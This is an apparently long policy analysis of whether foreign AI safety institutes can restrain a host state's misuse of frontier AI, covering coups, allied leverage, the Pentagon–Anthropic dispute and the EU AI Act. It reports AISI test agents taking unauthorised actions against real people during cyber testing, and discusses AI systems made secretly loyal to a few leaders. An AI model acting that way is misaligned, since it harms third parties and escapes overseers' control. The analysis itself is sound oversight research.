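A government may have trouble believing what the host state says about its own industry or its rivals'. In joint American and British testing, for example, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). CAISI's duties include promoting American interests, so an official in Jakarta might reasonably suspect it of understating a foreign competitor's ability. The joint report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI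 Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also carried the British institute's name, which should reduce that suspicion.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. But Britain is a close American ally, and AISI needs the goodwill of American companies to get their models. A sceptical government could decide that a British endorsement adds little to an American one.

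AISI's separate work is better evidence of its independence, because it produced a finding that American companies selling closed models would have preferred to be different. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

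Foreign governments can repeat tests of open-weight models on their own, so they need AISI's findings more for unreleased American models. A second institute's credibility matters most for those unreleased models, but its testing of them also depends most on the developer.

### Duplication, delay and weak institutes

Two institutes that run the same tests on one model have less time for other models. Fast releases and rising computing bills are already putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier AI, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI could overstretch its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset.

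Some repetition is still worthwhile. If two teams run the same test separately and get the same result, that result is less likely to be due to a mistake by one of them. There is much less reason to repeat a test for every minor model update.

The developer also has to spend time on each tester. OpenAI's technical staff met AISI about once a week and built special versions of its systems for the tests, and Anthropic was in daily contact with its government testers during critical phases. A second institute's testing need not delay a release by much if both institutes work at the same time, but if one has to wait for the other, the developer must either postpone the release or give the second institute less time.

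Private testers can do part of this testing. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns on its biological safeguards, and it also worked with other outside partners. After that much testing, one more government institute may find few new flaws. But the American government could silence a private American tester more easily than a British institute, and the private tester would not normally have access to British intelligence on who might misuse a model.

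More testing also creates more opportunities for accidents. In *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, Dunton (2026) describes how AISI's test agents acted against real people and organisations. On 28 July AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and the agents took unauthorised actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the rest. AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour and said that active monitoring would have revealed it sooner. An institute with fewer engineers might take longer to notice such behaviour.

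A weak institute may add almost nothing in return for these risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies like AISI. If one of these bodies has a 10% chance of finding the flaw in the first example, it raises the overall chance only from 60% to 64%, even if its work is fully independent. Its budget also affects its results. AISI found that the ability it measured in an agent changed when it raised the limit on the agent's computing power. An institute that can afford only short runs may therefore conclude that a dangerous model is harmless, and its government may relax as a result. Such an institute would probably do better to pick one danger that it understands well and that the larger institutes have neglected, and leave the rest to them.

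## How a foreign government's knowledge could restrain the host state

Knowing what an American model can do gives a foreign government no authority over how the American government uses it. To restrain the host state this way, the foreign government must first learn of the capability, then infer or detect that the host state is misusing it, be willing to object, and impose a penalty that matters to the host state. Model access and capability reports help directly with the first step and only a little with the others.

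### The argument from AI-enabled coups

The best case for outside overseers comes from research on how AI could help a small group seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, describe the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many soldiers to follow their orders and many officials to keep the state running, so enough refusals can stop a coup. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove that protection.

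Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to such a coup. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. The leaders of an AI project could make its systems secretly loyal to them, and that loyalty would remain when the armed forces adopted the systems. Or a few senior people could keep the best models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Among other protections, Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most capable systems with several independent parties.

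The same argument applies to foreign governments. A president seizing power could dismiss an American inspector or stop CAISI from publishing, but could not dismiss the head of the UK's AISI. A later article from Forethought argues that democratic middle powers, states with real diplomatic or industrial weight but no leading frontier developer, have a motive to help because they expect a democratic United States to be a more reliable ally. The article also warns that their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead, and recommends that they start making demands now, such as access to the specifications for how AI systems in the US government should behave.

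Sharing would help most against the third route, because a few officials could no longer keep a capability secret once foreign testers had examined it. It would help less against a hidden loyalty, which tests of the model's capabilities might not reveal. It might also do little to stop a leader from replacing officials with AI, because the leader could use models that were already publicly known.

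### Knowing what a model can do and knowing how a government uses it

Suppose AISI finds that a new model can read a million intercepted messages a day and pick out the people organising protests. AISI could not tell from this result whether the American government was using the model against protesters, against terrorists or not at all.

In a hypothetical case, a foreign ministry thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has this ability, and a 10% chance that the host government would use it against its opponents if the model had it. The chance of misuse is therefore 5% before testing. Confirming the ability raises that to 10%, but a minister who then accused the host government would still be wrong nine times out of ten. A reliable finding that the model lacked the ability would reduce the chance of such misuse to zero for that model. Testing is thus better at ruling out misuse than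 at proving it, provided that the testers have not underestimated the model.

A foreign government that knows what a model can do still needs other evidence to establish that the host state is using it that way, such as leaks, intercepted communications, procurement records or victims' accounts. Knowing the capability helps it interpret that evidence. For example, if the host state arrested many people who had only ever talked in private, a foreign government that knew the model could find such people would have more reason to suspect it had been used.

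The host state's misuse of AI abroad may be easier for a foreign government to detect than misuse at home, because that government can search its own networks for intruders. It cannot search the host state's networks or see the host's classified uses of AI. Even its information about events abroad may come through the host state. Tech Policy Press warns that many middle powers are rapidly adopting AI for defence while depending on foreign hardware. It counts American firms such as Starlink and the satellite-imaging company Planet Labs as part of the infrastructure behind AI-enabled military operations.

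The process can also fail at an earlier step. The foreign government may not get the model at all, or the host's agencies may retrain the model for their own purposes, in which case the version AISI tested is not the one in use.

### Deciding to object

Britain's response to American attacks on suspected drug boats shows how one ally behaved when detection was easy. The United States began the attacks in September 2025 and announced them publicly, sometimes with video. Britain, which has territories in the Caribbean, had for years helped the US Coast Guard locate such boats so that it could stop them and detain the crews. Bertrand (2025) reported for CNN, in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, that Britain stopped providing this intelligence about a month after the attacks began. Her sources said that British officials considered the strikes illegal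 and did not want to be complicit in them.

Britain had a legal reason to act. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* explains the rule on complicity in Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. A state shares responsibility for another's wrongful act if it assists that act, knows the circumstances and is bound by the same obligation. After 20 announced strikes, no government could plausibly claim not to know how the United States might use a boat's location.

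The same rule could apply to AI if an ally supplied data that it knew the host's models were using for unlawful killings. Testing a model would be a much weaker form of assistance, probably too remote from the killings for the rule to apply. The rule also gives a government a reason to avoid finding out what its ally is doing, since knowledge is part of what makes it responsible.

Britain did not object in public. A government spokesperson declined to discuss intelligence matters and called the United States Britain's closest ally, according to the Washington Examiner's *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes* (2025). US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said CNN's story was false but did not explain why.

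Colombia objected much more loudly. In November 2025 President Gustavo Petro ordered the security forces' intelligence services to stop dealing with American agencies until the strikes ended. His government reversed the ban within days, and the interior minister blamed a misinterpretation by the press and some officials, as Aranguren Hernández (2025) reported in *Colombia backtracks on intelligence sharing suspension with US*. The military cooperation at risk was worth about $400 million a year, according to IntelliNews' *Colombia suspends security intelligence ties with US over Caribbean operations*, though American aid was already falling sharply.

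Two months later, on the same weekend that an American operation removed Venezuela's president, Donald Trump accused Petro of making cocaine and said that intervention in Colombia "sounds good to me", according to Michigan Public (2026). Trump was talking about drugs, and nothing links his threat to the brief suspension of intelligence sharing, but other governments thinking of objecting would have noticed the threat.

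### Private protest and withheld intelligence

A private protest harms the objector least, and it lets the host change course without embarrassment. Canada told the United States it did not want Canadian intelligence used to target boats, but it continued to work with the Coast Guard. This preserved the useful part of the partnership, but Canada had to trust the United States to honour the condition.

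Mexico's approach may have achieved more. It opposed the strikes and then announced an arrangement for its own navy to intercept boats near its coasts, so that the United States would have less reason to attack there. An ally worried about AI surveillance might likewise offer to help investigate particular suspects if the host gave up searching everyone's messages.

Withholding intelligence goes further than a protest because the host loses something it wants. Allies have done this before. According to Just Security, Germany and other European countries froze intelligence sharing after revelations that the United States had used torture following the attacks of 11 September 2001, and France reduced cooperation over the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In October 2025, the Dutch military and civilian intelligence chiefs said publicly that they were withholding some information from the United States.

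The boat strikes continued anyway. They had killed 76 people when CNN reported the British suspension. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) gives the toll after one year. The 73rd disclosed attack, on 30 November 2026, raised it to at least 246, according to the Associated Press count cited in Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The killing slowed, with the first 76 deaths taking a little over two months and the next 170 more than a year, but no public evidence connects the slowdown to the allies.

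The British suspension may have kept Britain out of unlawful killings, as it was apparently meant to. It failed to restrain the United States, even though Britain knew about the strikes, thought them illegal and had something to withhold. An ally objecting to hidden AI misuse would be in a weaker position than Britain was.

### Military bases

An ally has more control over a base on its own territory than over information it has already sent. The Washington Times (2026), citing The Times of London, reports that under long-standing agreements the United States may use RAF Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean only for operations the British government has approved in advance. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 contained a similar consent rule for atomic weapons.

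Lendon reported for CNN that in February 2026 Prime Minister Keir Starmer refused to let American forces use either base for a pre-emptive attack on Iran, saying it could break international law. The United States and Israel attacked without the bases, and Trump said he was "very disappointed" in Starmer.

The British position then weakened in stages. On 1 March Starmer allowed the United States to use the bases to destroy Iranian missiles at source, and on 20 March the government extended this permission to strikes on sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate*. In July the next prime minister, Andy Burnham, let American bombers use the bases for raids on Iran, according to Carroll's (2026) *Burnham Lets Trump Use British Bases for Illegal War on Iran*, a hostile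 article that draws on Bloomberg.

Even the first, narrow permission was hard to police. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) casts doubt on whether anyone can keep defensive missions separate from the rest of a war. A rule that let the host state use an AI system to defend networks but not to attack them would also be hard to police, because both tasks start with finding security flaws in software.

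Britain's refusal delayed American use of the bases but did not prevent the war. Britain would have less control over AI than it had over the bases, because the host government can run an American model in an American data centre without needing anything on British soil.

### Chip-making equipment and markets

The Netherlands looks much better placed to influence the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and American AI development would slow down without new chips. Another Chatham House paper recommends that middle powers seek influence by becoming indispensable in this way.

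In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested the idea by interviewing senior former American and Dutch officials and studying the negotiations of 2022 to 2024, when Washington wanted the Dutch to stop selling some of ASML's older machines to China. The Dutch agreed to a deal in January 2023 but won some time, as ASML could keep shipping some machines until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

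The United States could have imposed its own terms at any point through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". When asked why Washington had not used it sooner, the former American officials mainly cited the Biden administration's commitment to its alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

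ASML depends on the United States for parts of its own machines. A subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, and ASML produces the extreme ultraviolet machines under an American government licence. Dylan concludes that a supplier has real leverage only if three conditions hold:

- the leading power cannot easily replace what it supplies
- the cutoff would hurt the leading power more than the supplier
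- the supplier can survive retaliation, including in other areas such as finance or defence

ASML meets the first condition but probably not the other two. But these interviews are limited evidence about host-state misuse. The dispute was over sales to China, and the Dutch might accept far greater losses if they thought American democracy was about to collapse. On the other hand, the officials had served a president who valued allies, and an administration that didn't value them would have less reason to hold back.

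Forethought's article recommends a more drastic threat. If the United States denied them frontier AI, middle powers could sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. They might also demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke a deal. The article presents these as ways to keep access to AI, but a government could use the same threats to deter misuse. The article also says that selling to China is politically far-fetched for now and that a world with several strong powers might be more prone to war.

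It would be less dangerous for a group of countries to close their markets to any developer that helped the American government spy on its opponents. The developer might then lobby Washington to stop the spying. But it may have little control over how an agency uses its model, and the countries that excluded it would have to use weaker AI.

### Help for opponents and courts

A foreign government's objection can also influence the host state through people inside it. In November 2025 two members of Congress, Himes and Castro (2025), wrote to the American director of national intelligence about the allies' restrictions on intelligence sharing. They quoted Petro's order, the Dutch intelligence chiefs and CNN's report on Britain. The allies had given them evidence that the boat strikes were damaging American intelligence.

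A foreign institute could similarly help by publishing what a model can do. If officials told a court that searching every citizen's messages was technically impossible, a report from AISI might show otherwise. The people bringing the case would still have to prove that the government had searched the messages, and the government could ask the court to exclude secret evidence.

Such help has to come early, because a leader who has already taken control of the courts and the legislature can ignore both. Open support from abroad may also discredit the opposition by letting the government call its critics foreign agents. Publishing a technical report carries less of that risk than passing it privately to one party.

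### Publicity and the AISI letter of November 2026

In November 2026 the British government based a public campaign on its institute's knowledge. On 28 November Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, telephoned Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he pressed them on what their own research showed, how much the pace of progress worried them and what governments should do.

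The next day AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote him a letter about the growing risks. They said that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. They were "highly uncertain", but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

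A government can learn a good deal from what companies disclose about their work, in addition to testing their models. For example, Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

At Burnham's request, AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on Monday 30 November. That day he cited its conclusions to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with AISI on independent evaluations, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He also called for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He accepted that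 the world could not wait until the G20 leaders met in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

He wanted the agreement to include four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

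The response was quick and unusually open, published two days after the calls. It shows that a foreign government can learn of a danger in American AI development and be willing to speak about it. But the danger was loss of control, in which AI systems stop doing what people want, and Burnham was not accusing the American government of misuse. None of the four guardrails clearly covers misuse by a government, unless "bad actors" includes governments. Accusing the American government of spying on its own voters would have done him much more harm.

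It is too early to know whether the campaign will change what developers or other governments do.

Publicity might restrain the host more if it wanted a foreign government's approval. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that middle powers can gain influence by certifying AI systems when great powers cannot verify each other's claims. Britain could refuse to certify a system until it learned how the American government was using it. The refusal would matter only if the United States needed to reassure a rival or a sceptical customer.

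### Preparing defences

Foreign governments can prepare their defences without proof of misuse or the host's cooperation. If AISI finds that a model can break into widely used software, Britain can repair its systems whether the likely attacker is a criminal, China or the United States.

Burnham announced several such preparations along with the letter. A cyberattack had just forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The latest budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. His AI minister advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disrupted the first (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

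Good defences also make misuse abroad less rewarding for the host state, so they might deter some of it. They do not protect the host's own citizens, whose government already controls the networks it would search.

### The odds for one government and for five

The chance of success falls with each of the four steps, as some made-up probabilities show. Suppose a foreign government has a 50% chance of learning about a dangerous capability. If it learns, it has a 60% chance of working out that the host is misusing the capability. If it works that out, it has a 40% chance of objecting, and if it objects, a 30% chance of imposing a penalty large enough to stop the misuse. The chance that all four happen is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.036, or about 4%.

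Guaranteed model access might raise the chance of the first step from 50% to 100%. That would double the overall chance, but only to about 7%, because the other three steps would be as hard as before. The 60% estimate for the second step is also optimistic, since the host's secrecy could easily push the chance far lower.

If five governments act independently and each has a 3.6% chance of succeeding, the chance that all five fail is 0.964^5, or about 83%, which leaves about a 17% chance that at least one succeeds. A host state might tolerate a 4% risk of a heavy penalty but not a 17% risk, so adding governments could deter misuse even if none of them had to act.

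However, the allies' chances of success are linked. Most would learn about a model from the same few developers or from AISI, and one order from the host could cut them all off. They would also rely on much the same evidence of misuse. Many depend on the United States for defence and trade, so one threat could silence several of them. The table gives the chance that at least one of the five allies succeeds if they always pass or fail certain steps together.

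| Steps that all five pass or fail together | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Learning of the capability | 16% |
| Learning and detecting misuse | 14% |
| Learning, detecting and objecting | 10% |
| All four | 4% |

In this example, relying on the same source of information weakens the group very little, but sharing the same fear of the host weakens it more. If the United States can defeat every penalty with one response, five governments can restrain it no better than one.

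Governments that coordinate could improve the odds at the later steps, because each might be more willing to object alongside others and a joint penalty would hurt the host more. If coordination raised the chance of objecting to 70% and the chance of an effective penalty to 60%, the group would succeed about 13% of the time, even if its members all succeeded or failed together. The allies that objected to the boat strikes did not coordinate. Britain stopped sending some intelligence, Canada set conditions on its own, and Colombia gave up within days.

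## Government and military uses that pre-deployment testing does not cover

Foreign institutes such as AISI mostly test commercial models shortly before their release. A host government that wanted to abuse frontier AI might use a version made for its own agencies, retrain a model on secret data, or connect an ordinary model to its surveillance systems. AISI could test the commercial model thoroughly and still know very little about these uses.

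### Models and deployments that foreign testers miss

The best-documented government version is Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security users. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. A lawsuit made many of the details public, and they appear in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

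Anthropic trains the commercial Claude to follow human values, runs safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, and requires users to accept a usage policy. The monitor on Claude Gov only records a risk score for prompts. It cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon's usage policy was also looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

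These differences affect what a user can get the model to do. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A foreign tester with access to the commercial version, or even a helpful-only one, would not know how the government version behaves.

An agency could also retrain a model on classified data, such as years of intercepted messages. The model might then repeat parts of those messages, so the agency would have to keep the weights secret too. Even CAISI's staff would need the right clearances to test the model, and a foreign institute would probably never learn that it existed. AISI could retrain the commercial version on secret British data to estimate how much retraining had improved the American one, but the estimate would be less accurate the more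 the two sets of data differed.

Pentagon officials have started using "government-tuned" frontier models on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It is unclear how the models were tuned. One official said that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil did not let users build agents. A foreign tester with the commercial product could therefore overestimate what American officials can do with AI.

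Agencies also build models into larger systems. The Pentagon used Claude to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carries a BBC report. A tester with Claude alone could not tell what data Maven fed it or whether anyone checked its answers before an officer acted on them. An agency can also replace the model in such a system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's top research official, told reporters in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved to other companies' models months earlier.

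Pre-deployment testing does not detect a change that affects only a model's usage terms. If a developer dropped its ban on domestic surveillance, AISI's test scores for the model would stay the same.

Finally, a developer may use a model internally for months without releasing it, and the model may be better than any on sale. Foreign governments depend on the company to tell them about it, but the host government may hear sooner. For example, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several American agencies before it let anyone outside the company use its Mythos model in April 2026.

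The table shows what a foreign institute could expect to see if developers cooperate about as much as they do now.

| Case | The model | The deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model under changed usage terms | Yes | No |
| Commercial model inside a larger government system | Yes, if the institute knows which model | No |
| Government version | Usually only the related commercial model | No |
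| Model retrained on classified data | No | No |
| Model used only inside the developer | Only if the developer offers it | No |

A developer could fill some of the gaps in the model column by giving testers access to more versions of its models. It can do much less about the gaps in deployments, because it may not know about those deployments.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon (which now calls itself the Department of War) worked together well until early 2026. The department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI systems would kill without human control. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, because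 it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not change or switch off a model that the Pentagon had installed.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency might legally buy millions of location records and use a model to work out who attends which protests.

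The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to use its weapons and intelligence. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. However, a president could use mass surveillance to make that removal harder.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. He also warned he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

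President Trump responded the next day by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

The Pentagon's reasons for the designation came from a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained that the company had become hostile in the press. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

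#### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, as Parloff explains on the legal site Lawfare. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic under that law on 27 August.

By then the government was arguing that Anthropic might poison a future version of the model, and no longer relied on the claim that the company could access a model already in use. Lin found no evidence for this, and noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She set aside the designation and granted a permanent injunction, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

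The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which has sole authority to review exclusions under a 2018 law. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation because it did not want judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during an active military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply stop buying a model that did not meet its needs, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports.

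The court upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that the person's motive is irrelevant. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

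Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and thought it required deception, but Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings can stand, because the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Lin's ruling was still in effect on the day of the appeals decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider boycott.

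On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A win might come too late to restore Anthropic's business with the Pentagon, which had reportedly stopped using the company's tools by early October.

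### How the intended uses became known

Testing Claude would not have revealed any of this to a foreign government. Anthropic learned from contract negotiations that the Pentagon wanted the limits removed. The public began to find out in January and February 2026, first from unnamed sources in the press and then from Amodei, Trump and Hegseth. The emails, the memo and the details of Claude Gov came out in court. Anthropic saw some of the papers behind its designation only after it had sued.

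Even Anthropic learned very little about specific uses. The phrase "all lawful uses" does not identify any of them, and a government may demand the right to do something without planning to do it.

Anthropic seems to have known little about past uses of its technology. According to press reports that it submitted to the court, Anthropic raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Since Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, it must have heard about the operation from someone else. A foreign institute that relied on Anthropic for information could learn from it only what Anthropic itself had found out.

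The public also knows about these terms mainly because Anthropic refused them. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. When a developer quietly accepts every lawful use, there is no dispute for reporters to cover or courts to hear, so foreign governments will tend to know least about the most cooperative suppliers. The penalties may encourage other companies to keep quiet. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if reinstated, would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50–100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

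Official announcements did not reliably show what American agencies were doing. In April, less than two months after Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began deploying Mythos.

Anthropic's limits should give allies little reassurance. The ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans, and the policy explicitly allowed some intelligence collection. If the Pentagon had used Claude to search the messages of every person in Denmark, it might not have broken the ban.

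### The national security exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets European regulators demand information from AI developers, but Article 2(3) exempts most military and intelligence uses. The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the article does not affect the states' national security powers, even when a state gives the work to a private company.

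The article also excludes AI systems sold, installed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a contractor. A further clause excludes systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes, such as an American system that sends lists of targets to a European army.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion covers only AI systems used exclusively for excluded purposes such as defence. The Act still applies to a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, and to a military system that the police later use. The exclusion also refers only to AI systems, while general-purpose models such as Claude fall under separate rules. Anthropic must therefore still follow those rules for a model it sells in Europe, even if the Pentagon also uses it.

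The EU AI Act would probably not cover Claude Gov even without the military and national security exclusion in Article 2(3), because the Act's rules for models apply only if the developer supplies the model in the EU. European regulators would therefore learn little about the Pentagon's use of AI if the exclusion were removed.

Sharing information with several governments would make more difference within Europe. If a European army bought an American targeting system, its officers would use it on European soil, but the EU AI Office could not examine it under the AI Act. The army's own government could negotiate a right to inspect the system in the contract, but it would not have to share what it found with the Commission or neighbouring countries.

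A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, so the Act may not apply to some of a company's work on unreleased models.

### What wider coverage would need

The easiest improvement would be for developers to tell foreign institutes when a government version of a model exists, which commercial model it comes from, whether anyone has retrained it, and which safeguards it lacks. The institutes could then test the nearest commercial equivalent with the same safeguards switched off. The existence of a government version need not be secret. For example, Anthropic and the US General Services Administration announced in August 2025 that they would offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

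Developers could also publish the usage terms they give to governments. If a ban on domestic surveillance were removed from those terms, an ally could at least ask why. But allies would learn little from terms that allow "all lawful uses" unless the government also explained what it considers lawful, and it may classify its legal opinions on surveillance.

A foreign government would need something like an attested deployment log to learn how a model is actually used. The chips running the model would sign a record of which model ran, when and how often. Each entry would contain a digital fingerprint of the one before, so nobody could delete or alter an entry without leaving a mismatch. An inspector could check the signatures without reading any prompts. Claude Gov's monitor already recorded risk scores on the government's side, so keeping such records is not a new idea.

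Signatures cannot show what a model was used for, so someone has to read at least some of the prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is part of an illegal search for protesters. An inspector who reads n prompts at random has a chance of 1 − 0.999^n of finding at least one. That is 63% for 1,000 prompts and 95% for 3,000. To reach 95%, the host would have to show a foreign inspector 3,000 real intelligence queries, and the inspector would still miss anything the host ran on machines outside the log.

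The American government would refuse to share logs of its queries because they would reveal whom it was watching, possibly including officials of the inspecting country. An enemy who obtained a log could also learn which model the military relied on most and search it for weaknesses. The Pentagon has shown little patience even with questions from a supplier. When one executive asked about one operation, Michael held it against the company, even though it had a Top Secret clearance.

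*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with protection from political and industry pressure and a path to mutual recognition with allies. The United States might find this easier to accept, and the agency would be harder to silence than CAISI. But Rasser designed it to handle security flaws in developers' models, so it would not automatically see how the Pentagon used those models.

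Cleared Americans, such as judges or congressional investigators, could instead read the sample of prompts and tell allies only whether they found misuse. That would protect the secrets, but it would make the allies depend on the institutions that a government bent on abusing its power would try to control first.

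## How the host state can cut off foreign access

Between June and September 2026 the American government restricted foreign access to frontier models in three ways, without passing a new law. It imposed an export licence requirement, then took part in choosing who received new models, and then asked developers to keep new models from AISI. It can also classify a model as secret or take over its development, but it has not yet used either of these stronger powers on a commercial frontier model.

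### From a request to a takeover

The host state's mildest option is to informally ask a developer to cut off foreign access. The request needs no legal authority and can take effect the same day. The developer may refuse, but it has good reasons not to annoy a government that buys its products and regulates its exports. A request is also hard to challenge in court, because the government has not formally ordered anything.

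The government can also help choose who gets a model early, as it does with the "trusted partners" under Executive Order 14409. Officials can shut out an ally by leaving it off the list. The exclusion takes effect as new models are released, so it is slower than a request but can become routine.

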